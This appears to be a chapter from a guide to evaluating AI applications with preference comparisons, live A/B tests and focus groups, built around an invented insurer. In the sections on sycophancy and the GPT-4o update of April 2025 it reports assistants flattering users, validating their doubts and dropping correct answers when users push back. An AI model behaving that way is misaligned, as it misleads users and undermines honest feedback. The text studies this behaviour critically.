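People also tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, who received replies that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In two experiments, participants read a reply about an imagined dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant.

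Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the supportive assistant more and were more willing to use it again. But compared with criticism, support made them 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The smallest of these effects came from the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

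A preference vote would therefore have favoured the replies that made people less willing to apologise. But each participant saw only one reply or assistant, so the experiments don't show which reply people would prefer side by side. Seeing a critical reply beside a supportive one might make the flattery more obvious. The experiments also had no neutral group, so some of the difference in ratings may be because participants disliked criticism rather than because they liked praise.

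Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help separate these explanations by including an ordinary assistant. They used GPT-5.4-mini to create four assistants and randomly assigned 200 people to discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of them. They told one assistant to put accuracy ahead of agreement, gave the ordinary one no special instructions, and told a third to be mildly agreeable and a fourth to be strongly agreeable.

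In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The accuracy-focused assistant ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary assistant and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one. Yet participants rated the accuracy-focused assistant lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary one. Making the assistant more agreeable brought no significant gain over the ordinary version, which already agreed with users often.

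Both studies therefore suggest that people penalise an assistant that disagrees more than usual. It's less clear whether they dislike the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expresses it. Naveed and Fain didn't vary warmth separately from agreement. Cheng and colleagues did in one experiment, and a warmer style didn't significantly change how people rated a reply's quality.

A chatbot's agreement can also make it harder for users to discover a mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who received random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted what its users already believed.

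At the invented insurer, a handler who has already decided to refuse a claim may prefer the letter that defends the refusal most confidently, so the team should give each comparison to a handler who didn't work on the claim. Customers who take part may prefer a letter that sounds as if the company will pay, so a high win rate among them shouldn't outweigh an error in the coverage decision.

### Whose preferences the average describes

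An overall win rate can hide opposite preferences between groups. Suppose handlers cast 700 of the invented insurer's 1,000 untied votes and choose the new prompt 60% of the time, while customers cast the other 300 and choose it 40% of the time. The new prompt again gets 540 wins, but it leads only because handlers cast more votes than customers.

Which group's judgment should count depends on the question. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends experts for judging safety and end users for judging satisfaction or practical usefulness. The insurer could let handlers decide whether a letter is correct and customers decide which of two correct letters is easier to understand. It should also report results separately for groups that might react differently, such as customers who read the letters in a second language.

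Differences in voters' preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that all versions fit on one scale. Suppose a third of voters rank three prompts A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The model would give all three prompts the same score, although every voter has a clear favourite.

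A model's rank also depends on the mix of tasks. In the November 2026 scores reported by IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon was first overall but fourth for building web pages. Claude Fable 5.2 was first for web pages and seventh overall, although at a slightly different setting. The invented insurer can't tell from either ranking which model writes better claim letters.

### Choosing a version before launch

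Side-by-side comparisons are most useful for choosing between prompts or models before users see either, and the team can finish one in days. They work best when both versions are usually correct and differ in clarity, tone or completeness. A case review is more informative for payment figures and other facts that reviewers can check.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, the invented insurer would need about 200 untied votes on separate claims. For a true win rate of 54%, it would need about 1,200. Each pair takes several minutes to review, so detecting the smaller difference may not be worth the reviewers' time, especially if one version is much cheaper to run.

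The insurer could first reject any version that makes too many material errors, then compare the remaining versions on a fresh random sample. It should decide beforehand how large a win would justify changing the prompt. If the result is inconclusive, it can keep the current prompt or test both versions with real customers.

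## Live A/B tests

A live A/B test randomly assigns users or cases to two versions of an application and compares the outcomes. The invented insurer could use one to find out whether a new prompt leads to fewer complaints, which reviewers can't tell by reading letters side by side. A test can also compare AI with no AI, as several of the studies below did to measure whether AI helps people work.

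### Planning a test

A test should normally change one thing. If an insurer replaced its prompt and model together and complaints fell, it wouldn't know which change had helped. But if it plans to release several changes together, it should also test the combination, because changes that work well separately can cause problems when combined.

Software then randomly assigns each new claim to the old or new version. Every letter about a claim should come from the same version. Otherwise, if a customer complains after receiving a letter from each version, it may be unclear which one prompted the complaint.

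Before the test starts, the team chooses one main measure, such as the share of claims that lead to a complaint within 30 days. A team that chooses afterwards can nearly always find something that improved. Even if the versions are equally good, a team that checks 20 unrelated measures has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level.

Complaints could also fall if the new letters led to overpayments, so the team names measures that must not get worse, often called guardrails, such as the share of letters with a material error. Guardrails need enough data too. If reviewers grade 400 letters from each version and about 5% contain errors, the margin of error on the difference is three percentage points, so the test could easily miss a rise from 5% to 7%.

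The team also sets the test's size and stopping rule in advance. When the test ends, the team counts every claim under the version the software assigned to it, even if the handler discarded the draft. Leaving out discarded drafts would remove many of the worst ones, and might make the version that produced more of them look better than it is.

### Why a before-and-after comparison can mislead

Suppose the invented insurer gave every handler the new prompt in March, and complaints fell from 4% to 3%. The prompt might have caused the drop, but perhaps a stormy February had brought many disputed claims. A randomised test runs both versions in the same weeks, on mixes of claims that differ only by chance.

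A before-and-after comparison can overstate an assistant's effect, as a test at Alibaba shows. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents on the company's shopping site Taobao. In January 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These agents' average chat fell from 534 seconds in the four weeks before the test to 508 seconds during the four-week test, a reduction of 5%. Compared with the agents who had no assistant, the reduction was only 1.1%.

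The two figures average the chats in slightly different ways, but most of the 5% fall would evidently have happened anyway. All the agents were in their first year and were probably getting faster with practice. The test also ran through the Lunar New Year, when customers may have had different problems.

Comparing agents who used the assistant with colleagues who ignored it would have been no better. Agents with lower customer ratings before the test tended to use the assistant more, so the assistant would have appeared to cause their lower ratings.

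### How many cases a test needs

A common rule for the number of cases in each version is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

To detect a fall in complaints from 4% to 3%, the invented insurer would use p = 0.035 and d = 0.01:

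16 × 0.035 × 0.965 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,400 letters per version.

If each claim gets one letter, the test would take a little over a month, plus 30 days for the last complaints to arrive. Smaller differences take many more letters to detect. A fall from 4% to 3.5% would require about 23,000 letters per version, or more than four months of the insurer's letters.

The rule assumes that letters are independent. They aren't if the insurer assigns whole handlers to a version, because letters from one handler tend to resemble each other. With m letters from each handler and a correlation of ρ between them, the team has to multiply the sample by

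1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 100 letters per handler and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Even this small correlation roughly triples the number of letters the insurer would need, to about 16,100 per version from 161 handlers.

Collecting more letters from the same handlers helps little. If the insurer had only 50 handlers per version, even an unlimited number of letters from them would give no more information than 50 ÷ 0.02 = 2,500 independent letters, so the test could never reach the required size. It could gain some precision by comparing each handler's results with their own record from before the test, as Ni and colleagues did with Alibaba's agents.

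Assigning claims instead of handlers avoids most of this problem, since each handler then works with both versions. But a handler who likes a phrase from the new drafts may start adding it to the old ones, which makes the versions look more alike than they are.

### Early stopping, novelty and spillovers

Stopping a test as soon as the new version is ahead, as managers watching the results may be tempted to do, makes a false positive more likely. If the invented insurer checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, it has about a 19% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good versions, instead of 5% with a single check. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate real improvements, because the team is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the new version's results.

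The simplest solution is to test for significance once, at the planned sample size. A team that wants to check the results ten times can use a stricter significance level, about 1%, at each check. Either way, the team should stop the test immediately if it causes serious harm, such as a letter that reveals another customer's medical details.

A result can also change as people get used to a version. Handlers might read the new drafts closely in the first week and skim them by the fourth, or distrust them at first and later find them useful. Plotting the difference week by week helps reveal either pattern. At Alibaba, agents used the assistant more as the test went on, and sent a growing share of its suggestions without editing them. Ni and colleagues think the agents were becoming familiar with the tool, but the agents may also have been checking it less.

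People in one group can affect people in the other. If handlers with the new prompt finish early and help colleagues with their queues, the old prompt's results improve too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect within each worker's caseload, from a second Alibaba test in August 2024. Of the 647 workers studied, 302 supervised an AI agent that answered some standard enquiries by itself. These workers' ratings rose by 0.09 points out of five on the chats the agent couldn't handle, apparently because they had more attention to spare. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the agent would also have raised ratings in the comparison group.

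### What Alibaba's tests found

In the first test, access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.04 points out of five and reduced the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%. It had no detectable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. There is therefore no sign that it helped agents solve more problems.

These are effects of having access to the assistant. Agents used a suggestion in about a fifth of chats, and 17.9% of those with access never used one. Assuming that access has no effect without use, the researchers divided the effect of access by the amount of use it caused, and estimated that using the assistant in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points. The smaller effect of access is more relevant to deciding whether to launch the tool, because a company can offer an assistant but can't be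 sure that staff will use it.

The average also combined opposite effects. Ratings rose for agents who had been doing badly but fell for the top fifth, whose customers also contacted support again more often. The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted how the best agents handled several chats at once. An insurer with mostly experienced handlers could therefore get a worse result than Alibaba did with first-year staff.

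The averages in Alibaba's second test hid a larger loss. Overall, ratings didn't change significantly and chats became 3.2% shorter. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on the standard enquiries that the AI agent could take. These were only 5.8% of all chats, so the drop barely changed the overall rating.

Wang and colleagues then asked when human intervention helped. When a worker took over because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, ratings were about the same as for similar chats that people had handled throughout, but they were 0.93 points lower when monitoring software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because these groups formed after the random assignment. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one from the control group, but matching can't guarantee that the customers were equally difficult.

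Alibaba gave each tool to all its workers the day after the test ended, before the last customers had time to return with the same problem. It had probably already decided to launch. A test can still reveal faults to fix later, but it's more useful if the team has agreed what result would delay the launch.

### METR's trials with software developers

Software developers have taken part in some of the most informative trials of AI at work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and asked them to list real tasks that needed doing. For each of 246 tasks, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers measured

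change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

The models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The gap between perceived and measured speed is more likely to last, which is a good reason not to replace an A/B test with a survey asking handlers how much time they save. Respondents to a May 2026 survey estimated their own speed-up at a median of three times (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added to their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

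One participant in the 2025 trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The comparison is still fair, because the coin toss came after the developer had submitted the task, but the result applies only to the kinds of task that developers were willing to do without AI.

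This had become a serious problem by the next trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes METR's attempt, begun in August 2025, to repeat the study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took 4% less time for the 47 new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

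METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they were withholding tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is worse than withholding tasks beforehand because the two sets of finished tasks are no longer comparable. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

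The invented insurer could have the same problem if it waited too long to test working with the assistant against working without it. Handlers who had relied on drafts for two years might resist writing letters from scratch, or save their hardest claims for days when they had the assistant.

In METR's newest design, all participants use AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from choosing tasks that suit AI. However, the pilot covers only one task, and because everyone used AI, it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than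 without it.

Trials in other occupations suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, gave a random selection of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI, which improved their performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, reports an experiment with 128 staff of an industrial company. AI made them faster at acquiring, presenting and creating knowledge. It improved the quality of their work in presenting and creating knowledge but reduced it in acquiring knowledge. At the invented insurer, an assistant might similarly help handlers to explain a decision but make them worse at finding the right clause in a policy.

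### Proxy measures

An A/B test can only compare versions on what the team measures. This is often a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for the real goal, and AI can increase the proxy much more than the goal.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted AI coding tools. Commits, the saved changes to a program, rose by 180% for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools. They worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases of finished software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

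Comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the latest tools, autonomous agents, because these can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%. The study also wasn't randomised. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, so some of the increase may reflect developers adopting AI just before they got busier. That could make all the figures too high, but it doesn't obviously explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

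A more likely explanation is that people still have to check the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 companies that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after companies adopted AI agents. The invented insurer's letters could have the same bottleneck. If the assistant doubled the number of drafts but a senior handler had to approve each one, customers might wait just as long for a reply.

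A proxy measure can mislead even in a randomised trial. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of an early code-completion tool at three companies and found that developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so even with 4,867 developers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can also rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before random assignment.

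Staff may also change their behaviour to meet a target. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the drop was in these useless queries. Monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7%. The company changed the target in different branches at different times, not at random, so the effect on sales is less certain than the evidence of gaming. A manager who judged the assistant by its usage would have thought the higher target was working better.

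### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval is also a proxy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. OpenAI ran into the same problem in a live test of ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's checks on a new version include an A/B test with a small number of users. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how they use the product. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o appeared to do well in this test, and its offline test results generally looked good too.

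Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the users' favourable results against the testers' vague unease, and it went with the users' results.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company realised something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

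OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

The A/B test then measured the new model partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will probably score higher on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are better. Blind reviewers could have caught the problem by grading a sample of conversations from both versions for excessive agreement.

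OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The two accounts include no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update.

When expert testers feel that a model is slightly off, it is better to delay the launch long enough to find out what they have noticed than to let their instincts overrule the numbers. Testers probably often have this feeling when nothing serious is wrong, and companies don't publish accounts of those cases.

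### Slow harms, rare harms and new versions

Most live tests last a few weeks, which is too short to detect some effects. A customer who dislikes the invented insurer's letters may say nothing and leave when the policy comes up for renewal. The insurer could keep a small random share of claims on the old version for a year after launch, but those customers would then get letters that it believes are worse.

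Another slow effect is on what staff can do without the tool. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 573 consultants. Those with ChatGPT did better on data science tasks outside their expertise, but afterwards, without it, they were no better than the others at answering technical questions. A live test of the insurer's assistant would measure how handlers perform with it, but not how they would cope when it was out of service.

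Live tests are also poor at detecting rare harms, such as a leak of another customer's details in one of every 2,000 letters. To detect a doubling of that rate, the insurer would need to send about 48,000 letters per version, exposing customers to dozens of leaks. Red teaming on a test copy is a safer and faster way to find such leaks.

Finally, a result applies only to the versions tested, and the insurer's supplier may replace the model a month later. Each full test takes the insurer two months, so repeating it after every change would be impractical. The insurer could run live tests only for large changes and use blind reviews for the rest.

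### Testing on people who don't know

Customers usually don't know that they are part of a live test. One defence is that companies change their products all the time without asking, and that giving everyone an untested version exposes more people to its faults. This argument is reasonable for a test of two letters that both meet the written standard but differ in clarity. It is much weaker if the team already suspects that one version makes more mistakes about payments, because the customers bear the risk while the insurer gets most of the benefit, and someone with a burst pipe can't switch insurers in the middle of a claim.

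Asking for consent solves part of the problem but changes who takes part. Volunteers for an early version, like those in OpenAI's proposed trial phase, are probably more interested in AI than other users and more forgiving of its mistakes. The insurer could instead tell all its customers that it tests different wordings, let them opt out, and exclude letters about deaths and serious injuries. Someone outside the product team could review each test plan beforehand. Academic researchers already work this way. Brosch and colleagues, for example, had university ethics approval and registered their plan in advance.

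Staff need protection too, because a test can affect their pay. Alibaba's workers earned a bonus based partly on service quality. In the second test, their pay for enquiries that the AI agent could take depended only on the number of chats, so the lower ratings there apparently didn't cost them money. If the invented insurer rewards handlers for low complaint rates, it should suspend that part of their pay during a test. Otherwise, handlers who happen to get the worse version will lose pay because of it.

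## Focus groups on bias and cultural fit

A live test might show that the invented insurer's Polish-speaking customers complain more often than others, but not what they dislike about the letters. The team can find out with a focus group, in which a moderator shows a few people with a shared background what the application wrote and asks them to discuss it. The discussion gives the team a list of problems and the reasons behind them, but doesn't show how common they are. The list often includes problems that outsiders would have missed, like the stereotyped names in Singapore's first red-teaming challenge.

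### What bias and cultural fit cover

Cultural fit is how well an application's output matches the way people live, as judged by those people. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, showed AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes to members of five African communities. Some faults were factual errors, such as a story that described umxhentso, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food. Others broke a social norm. A participant from Mozambique objected to a patient wearing a hat in a hospital, which is disrespectful in Mozambique. The Mozambican stories were in fluent Portuguese but overused a verb form typical of Brazil. Other stories had no errors but also no local detail, so they could have come from anywhere.

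Tone and forms of address matter especially in letters. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) examines formality, directness and softening phrases in translation between English and Japanese, because an accurate translation can still sound rude. *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* includes respectful titles and suitable spiritual references among its seven criteria for a mental health chatbot.

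Bias includes worse service for some groups as well as stereotypes. If the invented insurer's safety filter blocked drafts about damaged mosques more often than drafts about damaged churches, Muslim customers would wait longer for their letters, even though no letter contained anything offensive.

### How to run a focus group

The team recruits people who have the experience it needs to learn about, often through organisations those people already trust. *A four-phase framework for culturally responsive vaccine messaging* recommends three or four groups of six to ten people, normally speaking in their first language. Groups that try out a chatbot are often smaller, so that everyone gets a turn. It's worth trying the session on a few people first, as *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* did before its 90-minute sessions.

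The moderator works from a guide, a list of open questions with room for follow-ups. The guide in *Informing the cultural adaptation of a lung cancer screening shared decision-making* includes questions about what people would change in the materials' appearance and wording, and whether they want statistics about their own community. A moderator from the community may notice hints that an outsider would miss. In *Preferences for Chronic Pain Treatment Among Indigenous Peoples*, an American Indian nurse from the community and an outside researcher co-led the groups. The organisers also lent tablets and internet hot spots to people who needed them.

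Participants should see real outputs if the application already exists. *Perspectives of Hispanic and Latinx Community Members on AI-Enabled mHealth Tools* instead used illustrated stories about families with health devices, which works for a product that hasn't been built yet but can't reveal faults in actual answers. In *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention*, the team chose passages that might not suit young people in Jordan, such as a suggestion to go swimming, and asked for alternatives. This finds faults quickly, but participants should also see some ordinary outputs, or the focus group will miss faults that nobody expected.

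The team records and transcribes the discussion with the participants' consent. Researchers then label each relevant passage with a short description, called a code, and group related codes into themes. Finally, the team takes its findings back to the participants, who can correct misunderstandings and try any changes.

A survey reaches more people than a focus group, but mostly covers what the team thought to ask. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), for example, had 130 disabled participants assess a fixed set of 200 online comments for prejudice against disabled people. A one-on-one interview gives more privacy, which suits a customer whose claim involves a stigmatised illness. In a group, one person's remark can remind others of something similar or prompt them to disagree. Ochieng and colleagues used this by devoting a whole session to stories that participants had judged differently.

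### Disabled people and an early chatbot

Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, ran one of the early studies of this kind. They held 19 online groups with 56 disabled people, usually three at a time. The moderator gave a chatbot prompts, such as asking for a story about a person with disabilities doing their job or going on an adventure. Participants gave their first reactions, discussed whether the reply made assumptions or could offend someone, and then took over the conversation with the chatbot. Afterwards, they completed a survey about conversations from other groups.

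The chatbot mentioned wheelchairs more often than any other sign of disability. When one group asked about invisible disabilities, the chatbot generated a story about a girl with no arms or legs. In another story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. Participants objected that disabled characters were passive and that other characters moved them without asking. One wheelchair user said strangers in grocery shops did the same to him.

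Participants rarely called the replies offensive; they more often called them simplistic, extreme or unhelpful. The survey's standard questions about toxic, hateful and insulting language would not have covered many of these complaints. Participants suggested 33 further criteria, such as "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". These criteria are probably the study's most useful result, because evaluators can still apply them to newer models.

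The study is less informative about everyday use because every opening request was about disability. It doesn't show how the chatbot treated disabled people who asked about something else. Some participants also expected little from a chatbot and excused its mistakes. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports similar complaints about image generators from 25 disabled people across eight focus groups.

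Later results are more mixed. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled people to evaluate notes that GPT-4o and trained members of the disability community had written about ableist language. Participants agreed with both sets of notes equally and preferred GPT-4o's, though they valued the emotional depth of the human notes. A model that writes clichéd stories about disability may still be good at explaining why a sentence is ableist.

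People can't always see the bias that affects them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-based screening of résumés penalised disability-related credentials. An applicant sees only their own rejection, so a focus group of applicants probably couldn't have discovered this bias.

### Health advice in Pakistan and Latin America

*Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops in Lahore with 30 women at a public college, held to plan a chatbot about menstrual health that was later built. The women discussed local myths and put questions to ChatGPT on a researcher's phone. For period pain, ChatGPT suggested lying under a tree or upside down, which was no help to women without a private outdoor space. Snapchat's chatbot had once advised a participant to take a night walk, although going out at night there is considered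 dangerous.

ChatGPT also handled a local myth inconsistently. When asked whether "filthy blood" stays inside the body, it once replied that the blood is usually clean. Another time, it advised seeing a doctor if filthy blood remained, which made the myth sound like a medical fact.

The researchers based the chatbot's design on what they had heard. They put it on WhatsApp, which the women's cheap data packages covered, and made it understand Urdu written in the Roman alphabet and mixed with English. The workshops produced 47 questions and myths for its knowledge base, and a gynaecologist wrote the answers. Seven of the women tried an early version for a week, and the researchers used their comments to adjust it. Then 13 women used the chatbot for two weeks.

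The researchers and a doctor found no harmful or clinically inaccurate answers in that trial. But the trial involved only 403 messages, and the women had agreed to let the researchers read them, so they may have avoided their most private questions. The trial also had no comparison group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it's unclear how much the changes helped.

Workshops can also show what to test before anyone builds a product. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight workshops with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and the UK. After a mixed pilot, the researchers separated professionals from laypeople, because patients might hesitate to discuss health in front of doctors, and doctors might be less frank about patients. Participants made up stories about simple drawings so that nobody had to reveal their own illness.

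The researchers applied 107 codes to the transcripts, and many of the codes were about family. One participant in Lima said that clinic staff ask older patients who come alone whether they have children. Chatbot advice meant for patients who make decisions by themselves could therefore be medically correct but hard to act on. This is a reason to test conversations that involve relatives, but the workshops can't measure how often a chatbot would get them wrong.

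### From a theme to a measured rate

To measure how often a problem occurs, the team turns the theme into a written criterion, collects cases and has people grade them. Suppose Polish-speaking customers tell the invented insurer that it is disrespectful for a company to call them by their first name. The criterion could be that every letter in Polish uses the customer's title and surname unless the customer has asked otherwise. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen letters fail, the rate is 15%, with an interval from about 11% to 21%. The team can then change the prompt and grade a fresh sample.

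*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) followed these steps on a larger scale. Nine people in three groups, and 15 others working individually, commented on AI-written stories set in their parts of India. One story used "Phuphaji" for an aunt, although the word means an uncle. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories, such as clichés, cultural inaccuracies and linguistic errors. Then 108 native speakers of Indian languages used the categories to mark faults in 540 new stories by six models.

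Annotators found at least one fault in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.4 each. The average is more informative, since a story of about 1,000 words offers many chances for a mistake. Both figures depend on how strict the annotators were. Each story had only one annotator, so the researchers couldn't check whether two people would mark the same faults, and they had no human-written stories for comparison. The differences between languages are more convincing, because annotators read stories in both English and their own language. Compared with English, faults were 56% more common in languages with a moderate amount of digital text, and about four times as common in those with the least.

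The researchers also turned the marked faults into a quiz. The models answered 76.9% of the questions correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so they could often answer questions about details they had gotten wrong in their stories. The invented insurer should therefore grade its letters rather than ask the model how to address a Polish customer.

Unequal treatment calls for matched cases. Suppose someone in a group mentions that the insurer took weeks to write about a damaged mosque. The team could take 400 old claims for damaged buildings and make two versions of each, identical except that the building is a church in one and a mosque in the other:

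| | Mosque version blocked | Mosque version drafted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church version blocked | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Church version drafted | 20 | 374 | 394 |
| Total | 22 | 378 | 400 |

The filter blocks 5.5% of the mosque versions and 1.5% of the church versions. It blocked only the mosque version of 20 claims and only the church version of 4. If the filter treated both alike, these 24 claims should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur by chance in only about one in 650 tests.

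Consultation can supply test cases as well as criteria. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. The researchers turned the interviews into eight health themes and a grading standard. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue.

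Native speakers also graded the answers of three models. Two LLM judges used the same criteria, but their scores correlated more strongly with each other (about 0.40) than with the native speakers' scores (about 0.13).

An LLM judge's reliability can also vary between communities. In Ochieng and colleagues' study, 19 people scored stories about their own communities from 0 to 100. Five LLM judges' scores correlated strongly with those of Luo participants from Kenya (0.82 to 0.89), but not reliably with those of Xhosa participants from South Africa. For the Mozambican stories, the judges scored 35 to 45 points too high on average. Participants there agreed that nearly all the stories were poor. They disagreed about which were better, so a weak correlation would be unsurprising. The insurer would have to check its judge separately on letters in each language.

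### Community evaluation platforms

A focus group sees a few outputs in an hour or two, while a community evaluation platform can collect reports for weeks. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension for this purpose. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user describes what they wanted and how it went, gives a rating from 1 to 5, and shares a link to the transcript.

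In a two-week pilot, 26 students were asked to report conversations that seemed worth reflecting on, and the researchers analysed 194 of them. The average rating was 4.19, yet in 23% of conversations the student's comments or rating suggested that ChatGPT hadn't met their goal. One student noted that about 10% of the information in a long conversation was inaccurate but still rated it 4 out of 5, so a team that looked only at ratings would have counted it as a success.

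Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single question. The follow-ups probably didn't cause most of these failures, since people often ask again because the first answer was bad. Both rates cover only conversations that students chose to report.

The pilot shows that the tool works, but it didn't test cultural fit. A community organisation could adapt the form to ask about dialect or disrespectful wording. The researchers wrote the pilot's questions themselves, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest that future projects use focus groups to let the community choose the questions.

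### What 36 participants can show

Suppose the invented insurer holds six groups of six Polish-speaking customers. If these 36 people were a random sample and 10% of all such customers held a certain concern, the chance that at least one participant held it would be

1 − 0.9³⁶ ≈ 98%.

For a concern held by 1% of customers, the chance would be only 30%. People also don't mention everything that bothers them. If each person with the more common concern had a 50% chance of raising it, the chance of hearing about it would fall from 98% to 84%. A few groups will therefore probably reveal common concerns but can easily miss rare ones.

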